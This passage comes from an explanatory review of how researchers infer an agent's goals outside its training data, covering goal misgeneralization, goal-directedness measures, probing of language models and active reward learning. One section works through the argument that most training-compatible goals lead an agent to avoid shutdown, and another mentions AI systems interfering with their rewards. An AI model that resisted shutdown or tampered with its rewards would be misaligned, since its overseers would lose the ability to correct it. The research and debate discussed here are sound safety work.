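Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the scores of policies trained on the learned reward. Adding 100 to the reward of a locked room would leave every score unchanged, but it would change a ranking of unvisited states.

A learned reward can lead to better scores than the true reward, as it did in the hammering task. When Yue and colleagues trained policies in the real environment, training was also more stable with CLARE's reward than with the true one, which they attribute to the conservatism built into the learned reward. The learned reward is therefore a good training signal, but it is a less accurate description of what the expert wants if the expert doesn't mind the risks it penalises.

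The theoretical guarantees have a similar limit. Zeng and colleagues prove that their method needs good data only on the states and actions the expert visits, which they present as an advantage because it greatly reduces the data required. The guarantee concerns how well the learned reward predicts the expert's actions in those states, so it doesn't cover the eleventh room.

Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned from one dataset to label the steps in another, which contained more varied behaviour, and trained a new policy on those labels. It performed about as well as a policy trained by running the whole method on the second dataset. The reward therefore worked on steps outside the data used to learn it, including some that an expert would be unlikely to take. But a policy can do well as long as the labels favour good steps over bad ones, so its score can't show whether the reward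 ranks the bad steps in the right order.

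## Does a policy pursue the same goal outside its training data?

More data and better methods can reduce the errors in estimated values, but extending preferences from recorded states to unfamiliar ones also requires assuming that the policy has preferences about the unfamiliar states and that those preferences continue the ones in the data. Either assumption can be false. In the flooded room, the household robot might spin in circles, which would leave no preferences to base the weights on. Or it might steer skilfully around the floating furniture to a place that nothing in the recordings suggested.

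Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains skilful outside its training data but pursues the wrong goal.

### When the coin moves

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged enemies well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

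Success rates can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. But a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training levels equally well because the coin is at the end. They lead to very different weights once the coin moves. Suppose the coin is twelve steps before the end, the agent can walk back, and each goal gives a reward of 10 for reaching its target. With γ = 0.9, the coin goal gives the coin state a value of 10 and the end state a value of 0.9¹² × 10 = 2.8. Under the end goal, these values are swapped. If we weight just these two states with β = 1, the coin state gets 99.9%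 of the weight under the coin goal and less than 0.1% under the end goal. An investigator who knew that the designers had rewarded only the coin would probably pick the coin goal, and would then put nearly all the weight on a state the agent runs past.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins wherever they were.

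But data that distinguish two goals don't guarantee that the agent learns the right one. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a small region around the corner. Reaching the corner now earned no reward unless the cheese was there, yet the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

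An agent can also treat a means as a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

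### When the value estimate and the policy disagree

An investigator could also read a value estimate from the critic, a part of the CoinRun agents' networks. The critic guides the policy during training, but the finished agent doesn't use it.

Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. This suggests a goal such as "reach the wall". To test this, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent with the critic's preferences would have stayed there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

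Weights based on the critic would therefore have been higher for a place the agent runs past, as would weights based on the designers' reward. The error in this case arose because the critic and the policy had learned different things from the same levels, not because data were scarce or estimates were noisy.

An investigator may want to know whether a policy has any goal in a new environment before asking which one. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a trajectory is explained by an agent pursuing one of many possible goals or by an arbitrary policy with no goal. They tried this on a small grid in which any square could be the goal. A policy that went to the goal's old square after the goal was moved had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new. They note that the calculation quickly becomes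 intractable in larger environments.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Ideally, an investigator could predict a policy's preferences before running it in new states. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict them from the policy's training history.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents learned one goal each. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent on eight different second goals, producing another 96 agents. They also trained 190 agents in mazes that contained a worthless second object as a distractor.

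Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 276 pairs, including objects with a new colour or shape, and ran each agent 100 times per pair.

The agents mostly made consistent choices between these objects, although training didn't require them to. Brown and Young gave every object one score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of cases. These agents do have preferences about unfamiliar states, so the first half of the assumption is a good approximation for them.

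It is less clear whether those preferences still reflect the training goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An investigator therefore can't assume which of the two will matter more.

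Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. In these cases, reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how they change during training. The value of an object is

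v = φ · S w.

Here φ lists the object's colour and shape, and S is a table, shared by all agents, that determines how quickly they learn to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

exp(v_a) / (1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. In each stage of training, the method adjusts w to increase

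J = p + τ h(p).

Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is an uncertainty bonus that stops the values from growing without limit. Without a distractor, the goal's value moves toward 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so this limit is 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal in about 81% of runs. The next stage starts from the w the previous stage produced.

Their fitted table lets us work through an example. Suppose that all values start at zero and that each stage of training runs to completion. Training on a red diamond raises its value to 1.43, and because a red cross has the same colour, its value rises to 0.60. If the agent then trains on the red cross, it needs to add only 0.83, which it divides between the colour and the shape. The final values are:

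| Training | Value of red | Value of the cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Both agents value the red cross at 1.43, so recordings of them in mazes that contain only a red cross would look much the same. But they would make very different choices between a blue cross and a red ring.

The model also explains how an old goal can persist without appearing in later training data. If the agent trains first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, the cross ends with a value of 1.43 and the diamond still has a value of 1.30. When the agent reaches one of the two, it would choose the cross only about 53% of the time. An investigator who recorded only the second stage would never see a blue diamond and would have no reason to give it nearly as much weight as the cross.

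When Brown and Young fitted the model to all 298 agents, it predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of cases, again leaving out near-ties. The figure fell to 79.0% when they ignored runs that reached neither object, which is the fairer test of how well the model ranks the objects. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same two tests.

These percentages come from agents used to fit the model, but the model's main error measure was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting. That error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for guessing and 0.09 for the best possible model that gives each object one fixed score per agent. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals far better than guessing.

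The history of an agent's goals clearly matters, but their order matters less than the individual examples suggest. A version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well, at 87.1% and 78.6%. All the agents had the same kind of network and learned the same kind of task, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption suits coloured shapes, but an agent might like docks and like darkness without liking docks in the dark.

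### Goals compatible with training

Brown and Young need a lot of data to predict specific preferences. A more abstract argument concerns only the choice of whether to shut down, and it requires no knowledge of how the network generalises.

The argument starts from the set of training-compatible goals. A reward function belongs to this set if the trained policy's actions are best under it in every state visited during training. The set is close to the feasible reward set, but it is defined using states from the policy's training rather than from an investigator's recordings. Training doesn't limit the rewards of states that are cut off from the visited ones, so we can swap those rewards freely and still have a training-compatible goal.

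Suppose the robot starts in an unfamiliar building and can't get back to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, or go to one of three rooms and stay there. One compatible goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutting down and rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step in the three rooms. With γ = 0.9, staying in the best room is worth 3, so the robot shuts down.

Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward of one of the rooms lets the robot collect 5 per step in that room, or 50 in total, so it stays on. There are three such swaps, one for each room, and the resulting goals fit the training data exactly as well as the original. So for every compatible goal that favours shutting down, at least three favour staying on. With n rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals made by rearranging the same rewards lead the robot to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99% with 99 rooms.

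The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal during training and that every compatible goal is equally likely. The number of states and actions must be finite, the rewards can't be negative, and the agent must be patient enough for a repeated reward to outweigh a single one. The agent must also be unable to return to any training state. Moving the coin in CoinRun meets this last condition, since the agent can't put the coin back. Opening the eleventh room doesn't if the robot trained in the other ten and can drive back to a dock in one of them.

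Even if these conditions hold, the argument doesn't help much in setting preference weights. Swapping the rewards of two rooms also swaps their weights, so the argument gives no reason to weight one room above another. It only suggests that shutting down will rarely be the robot's favourite option.

Critics object mainly to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Almost none of the reward functions that fit the cheese mazes would make the mouse go to the upper right corner in new mazes, so it would have been very unlikely to go there if training had picked a goal at random. The critics hypothesise that agents learn to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, which predicts the mouse's behaviour much better.

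Defenders reply that they predict only that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown, not which goal it will learn. They also expect that an agent that pursues things associated with past rewards will need to stay on. The critics think this may well be true, but point out that the proof doesn't establish it, because the proof depends on the goal being chosen at random.

The results from Brown and Young support the critics on the narrower point, because a model fitted to other agents couldn't have predicted the values of new objects if training had set those values at random. But neither those agents nor the ones in CoinRun had the option of shutting down, so the experiments don't test the conclusion itself.

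Another objection is that a reward function may be a poor description of what a trained network does. Rewards update the network during training, but the network needn't contain a reward function or try to maximise one. People who raise this objection cite the CoinRun agent that ran past the state its critic (the network that estimates value) rated highest. Defenders answer that the policy only has to act as if it were optimal for some reward function, which need not match the critic's estimates or appear anywhere inside the network. This answer seems right, but it weakens the claim, because we can find a reward function to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The fit is good evidence only when the reward function also predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

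### Classifiers for goal-directed policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure whether a policy resembles policies that are optimal for some reward function. They generate policies in three ways:

- choosing an action at random for each state
- giving every state or transition a random reward and finding a near-optimal policy for those rewards
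- doing the same, but with rewards close to zero in most places.

They regard the last kind, with sparse rewards, as the most goal-directed, because an agent with few rewards has to plan further ahead. They then train a classifier to distinguish two of these groups, using equal numbers of each, and define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = p / (1 − p),

where p is the classifier's probability that π belongs to the more goal-directed group. A policy with p = 0.9 therefore scores 9.

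In environments with ten states, the best clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a game with 500 states in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and the classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart well.

The classifiers did less well on unfamiliar kinds of policy. Policies trained on Taxi's own reward got ratings typical of dense rewards, although most of that reward comes from a single successful delivery. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, whereas the sparse-reward policies used to train the classifiers could collect their rewards repeatedly.

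In a more revealing test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no consistent set of values could explain its route. These policies should have received lower ratings, but the ratings hardly changed. The ratings also didn't change when Xu and Rivera switched every action but kept the taxi still wherever it had stayed still before. The classifiers were apparently measuring something like how often a policy stays put. Like the CoinRun agents, they had mistakenly learned a feature that correlated with the right answer in training. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

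They got more encouraging results with copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the copies on maths problems, training each on every token (a word or part of a word), ten random tokens per sequence, or only one. A classifier trained on the internal activations of models fine-tuned on one set of problems correctly ranked models fine-tuned on another set by how many tokens they had learned from. The classifier can therefore detect how sparse the training signal was in models it hasn't been trained on, but this doesn't show that a sparser signal gives a language model more of a goal.

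### Looking inside a language model

A game-playing agent has to learn its goal in training. A language model can receive one in its instructions, though habits from training may still influence what the model does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines this in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

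The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task and didn't just favour certain directions.

Adding a key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An investigator who took the instructions as a complete description of the model's goal would give too little weight to squares with useless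 keys.

A model can also make wrong moves because it represents the grid incorrectly. To test this, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It located the agent and the goal only roughly, but was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe had decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches could be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Over all moves, however, the real grid explained the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 83%). When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the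 goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

Probes could also decode some of the model's plans. Just before the model answered, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned about the problem, a probe was correct only 42% of the time, but longer sequences of moves were easier to predict at that earlier point.

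A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The probes provide useful evidence about what the model might believe, but they don't yet show that the decoded maps cause its moves.

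### Is there a fact about which goal it is?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions whether any of these methods could find a policy's true goal. One problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always add another detail to the goal that the mouse's behaviour so far neither confirms nor rules out.

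Whether a policy keeps its goal in a new environment depends partly on how somebody described the goal beforehand. When the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line went to the yellow gem, it changed goals if its original goal was to reach lines, but not if it was to reach yellow things. Langosco and colleagues accept this, since they call the agent's behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines.

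Looking inside the network may not reveal the policy's goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. The paper supports this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. Part of the goal may also lie outside the network. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese without representing cheese.

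The grid study was partly a response to such criticisms. Its researchers agree that behaviour alone isn't enough, and they use probes to look for a map and a plan without assuming that the goal has a particular place in the network. They also read the activations of a single model, which is much easier than finding a common sign of a goal in the weights of a thousand separately trained networks, so the failure of those classifiers doesn't show that the grid probes must fail. But the researchers still had to choose a goal before they could call a move right or wrong, and they chose the square named in the instructions. A sceptic can fairly reply that the probes help explain how the model pursues a goal that the researchers had already picked out.

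The sceptical argument weakens claims about a policy's true goal more than it weakens preference weights. Even by the paper's account, measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents predicted most of the choices not used in the fitting, whether or not the agents really wanted anything.

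A vague description can still make the weights useless. "The robot seeks the dock" might mean that it seeks docks or that it seeks electricity, and the two goals give very different weights to a dock without power. If the engineers want to include that dock in their test, they have to say which goal they mean.

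## How can a claim about unvisited states be tested?

Once the engineers have specified the goal exactly, they can test for it in a new environment. The test is useful only if the rival goals would lead to different behaviour there, as the dock goal and the light goal would in the eleventh room.

### Choosing the tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches the same person in many tasks. The person's reward in each task has two parts:

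Y(s) = θ(s) + R(s).

The learner knows R, the reward for the current task, and has to infer θ, what the person cares about in every task. For a driver, R might reward parallel parking, while θ includes courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It picks a reference state and sets that state's reward to 0. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state for good. If the person stays, θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if they leave, it is at most 0. The learner then changes R(s) and watches again, which halves the range of possible values for θ(s). A demonstration here shows what the person does from every starting state, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to estimate each one to within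 about 0.001.

The engineers could try this in the eleventh room by placing the robot on a tile and offering it different rewards for staying there instead of leaving. But the robot would have to add the reward to whatever it already values. Such a reward may be hard to find, since the language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't write better texts when offered prizes they ranked highly. According to Amin and colleagues, a slightly longer proof works without such rewards if the learner can change the environment instead.

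Because the learner often can't choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one designed to make the learner fail. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If that policy is worse than the person's own by more than ε, it counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

The learner keeps track of the possible values of θ with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that contains all of them, and acts as if the point at the centre were correct. After a surprise, it knows that the true θ favours the demonstration over its own proposal, which rules out half of the ellipsoid. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half and continues. The volume shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, so with d unknown rewards the number of surprises is at most

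2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065, however many tasks there are. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes any algorithm makes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

A learner can stop making wrong predictions without knowing θ. If every task takes place in one of the ten filmed rooms, the learner can avoid mistakes by copying the robot, without settling the question about docks and light. A long run of correct predictions is therefore good evidence only about similar tasks. The learner has found θ, to within ε, only once no possible task could lead it to a wrong prediction.

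These results assume that the person acts optimally in every task, that θ never changes and that the learner knows the dynamics. The person must also notice when a proposed policy performs too poorly.

### Choosing where to watch

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who can make mistakes. The learner starts each demonstration in the state with the highest expected information gain, where a demonstration should most reduce the learner's uncertainty.

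For example, suppose the dock goal and the light goal are equally likely, and the robot takes the step its goal favours 80% of the time. If the two goals favour opposite steps in the eleventh room, watching one step there yields 0.28 bits of information about the robot's goal on average, while watching a step in one of the ten filmed rooms yields none.

Watching an expert where its actions are hardest to predict can fail to reveal its goals. Bajgar and colleagues show this in a grid with mud, water, lava and a "jail" that the expert can't leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert moves at random. An earlier method that looks for unpredictable actions can keep starting demonstrations in the jail forever, although they reveal nothing about the mud, water or lava.

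The best place to watch also depends on what the investigator wants to know. Bajgar and colleagues propose two rules for choosing states. Reward-EIG selects them for the information they would give about the reward itself, while PAC-EIG selects those where a policy based on the current estimate might make a serious mistake. PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee that, with enough demonstrations, the learned policy will probably be close to optimal, the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes. But once the best action in a state is clear, PAC-EIG is unlikely to select that state again, even if the rewards behind that action are still uncertain. Reward-EIG is therefore the better choice for an investigator who wants to know the robot's goal.

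In the study by Villin and colleagues, the learner chooses whole environments in which to see demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment where it has the most left to learn. Villin and colleagues prove that the learned reward's worst loss in these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

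In other environments, there can be a further error that demonstrations never reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that can't be learned from any of the available environments. If the eleventh room is locked in every building on the list, it doesn't matter which of those buildings the engineers choose. They need a building where the room is open.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with three goal squares. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert wandered at random there, which showed that the squares it could reach were all equally rewarding. A real robot with nothing to gain might stand still, which would be harder to interpret.

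In another experiment, they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in a varied set of environments and tested those rewards in 1,000 new ones. The worst loss was 0.13 for the version without the first phase, 0.17 for an earlier method of designing environments, 0.20 for cycling and 0.24 for demonstrations from a single environment. All the environments were small, and the experts were simulated agents that behaved exactly as the method assumes.

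### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

Some tests are too dangerous to run, such as starting the robot at the top of a staircase. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical trajectories and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It trains a reward model on the labels and uses that model to generate the next questions. Each question is the trajectory τ that maximises

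J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under a model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. J measures how useful the question should be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it. They look for trajectories

- with the highest predicted reward, to find states that the model wrongly considers good
- with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states
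- on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- that differ most from those the person has already labelled.

The trajectories with the highest predicted reward lead to states that would also get large preference weights under the current model. Asking about these trajectories therefore directly checks for the overestimates that such weights magnify.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a square area with a goal region in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner and had little reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

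The first demonstrations led up and to the right into the goal region, so the reward model also predicted high reward further in that direction. ReQueST's first high-reward questions were therefore about the far upper right corner. The user labelled those states neutral, and later high-reward questions clustered inside the goal region.

The final reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states, and the ReQueST agent never entered the trap. In two comparison methods, the questions covered only states that an agent had visited in training. Those methods detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But the ReQueST agent completed the task in only roughly 60% to 80% of runs, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019).

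The experiment was designed so that asking about unvisited states would help. The user was a program that knew the true reward. With λ set to 0, ReQueST could query any point in the square without finding a route to it. When the agent was instead tested from its usual starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods.

Reddy and colleagues also removed each type of question in turn. In the navigation task, performance dropped only when they removed the questions on which the reward models disagreed. In a car racing game, removing the low-reward questions reduced performance the most. The high-reward questions had exposed a real mistake, but the other types could apparently compensate when those questions were removed. An investigator with a limited number of tests should therefore probably use some of them on uncertain states, even if those states have little preference weight.

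ReQueST learns what the person wants, which may differ from an existing robot's goals. To test a claim about the robot, the engineers could generate scenarios the same way but run the robot's software in them instead of asking a person for labels.

### Real people and learned simulators

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for a learned simulator, and labelling the simulated clips took another 10 hours.

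The whole process had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all the falls during training were due to mistakes by the contractors. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, while a standard agent collected all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies on people recognising unsafe states, and that future AI systems may find ways to interfere with their rewards that people can't recognise.

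ReQueST's repeated rounds of questions also take a lot of computing time. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead let a person drive a simulated car for a few minutes, including into danger. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and can give a safety reason for each choice, such as one car going onto the grass. This method took much less computing time. The reasons made the final agent safer in the respects people mentioned, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of its safety.

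These methods are limited by the accuracy of their simulators. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, a simulator that isn't updated fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. So if a candidate goal sends the robot somewhere new, the simulator may be least reliable where the candidate most needs testing. One safeguard is to compare simulated and real runs wherever a real run is safe. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) pairs each generated video with a real run that has the same starting point and actions, and uses the pairs to check the rewards predicted from the videos.

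### When the designer has forgotten something

Sometimes an investigator has a written reward function instead of recordings, but it may leave the same gaps. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect the robot to encounter any. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into lava.

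Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the environments she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment M:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

The vector w contains the true reward for each feature, such as a tile of grass, and w̃ contains the rewards Alice wrote down. φ̃ is the average number of times a robot that follows w̃ encounters each feature in M. A higher β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

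P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) over all the reward functions Alice could have written.

If M contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. The true reward for lava then has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If the prior treats lava separately from the other features, reading Alice's reward function leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before.

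The robot draws several possible reward functions from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. Suppose the reward for crossing a lava tile is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut over one such tile otherwise earns 1 more reward than the detour. The shortcut is better by 1 on average but worse by 9 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a related test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

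In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and received 50 numbers describing each tile. It still avoided lava well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target and the designer set a reward for each category. In that case, the robot had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that explained behaviour planned on those categories, which made the inference harder.

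Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour is given a reward of zero. If the robot measures every reward relative to one particular action, that action scores 0 under every possible reward function, and the robot will choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. In the researchers' tests, the best zero point was the average behaviour in training, which encourages the robot to act as it would have in training.

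Less extreme rules are possible. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can cross a tile with an unknown reward or go around it. Crossing is worth 8.0 on average and going around 5.2, so an agent that maximises the average crosses. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, crossing is worth only 2.7 and it goes around. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

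An investigator who wants to understand a goal can use the distribution over rewards without the cautious plan. If the inference leaves a state's reward as uncertain as it was before, any claim about that state comes from the prior, so the state is a good candidate for a test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

### What no amount of behaviour can show

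Suppose the engineers could test the robot everywhere, so that they knew its action in every state. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even this wouldn't reveal its goal. They describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The planner includes all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If we know nothing about it, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner will turn that reward function into that policy.

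Three strange explanations fit any policy perfectly. In the first, the agent values nothing, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state, and it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the agent gets a reward of -1 for the action it takes, and it always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

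Any sensible explanation has an opposite that predicts the same actions. The opposite of "the robot likes the dock and plans well" is "the robot hates the dock and always does what it hates most". We can't tell which is right by watching the robot in the eleventh room or any other room.

The two explanations give very different preference weights. In the example with four states worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, reversing the reward changes the values to 0, −1, −2 and −3. With β = 1, the weight of the robot's apparent favourite state falls from 64% to 3%, and the weight of its apparent least favourite rises from 3% to 64%.

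Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three strange explanations need only a few more instructions than that program, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing a sensible explanation also takes only a few instructions, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the robot likes or hates the dock.

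They also argue that a realistic explanation of a person is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and it is less convincing for a household robot, because "seeks the dock by the shortest route" may be about as short as any other explanation of its behavior.

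The result doesn't prevent us from predicting behaviour. Explanations that fit the policy in every state all predict the same actions, so we can use any of them. We can also still compare goals if we assume the robot plans reasonably well. But we need to know more than the robot's actions to say what it wants, or what it would do if it were better at getting it. If we tried to help the robot but had the sign of its reward wrong, we would keep it away from the dock.

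Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing ingredients normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we can't learn them from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong don't list them all. They consider it too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random mistakes, and too weak to assume only that the explanation is simple. One approach they find promising starts with a planner that makes random mistakes and then adapts it to the systematic mistakes in the data.

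Every method that infers a goal from behaviour makes a normative assumption. The Boltzmann model, for example, requires β to be positive, which excludes the robot that hates its dock. This seems safe for a robot trained to earn reward. It is less safe to assume that the robot has no systematic biases, such as a tendency to turn left.

### What to report

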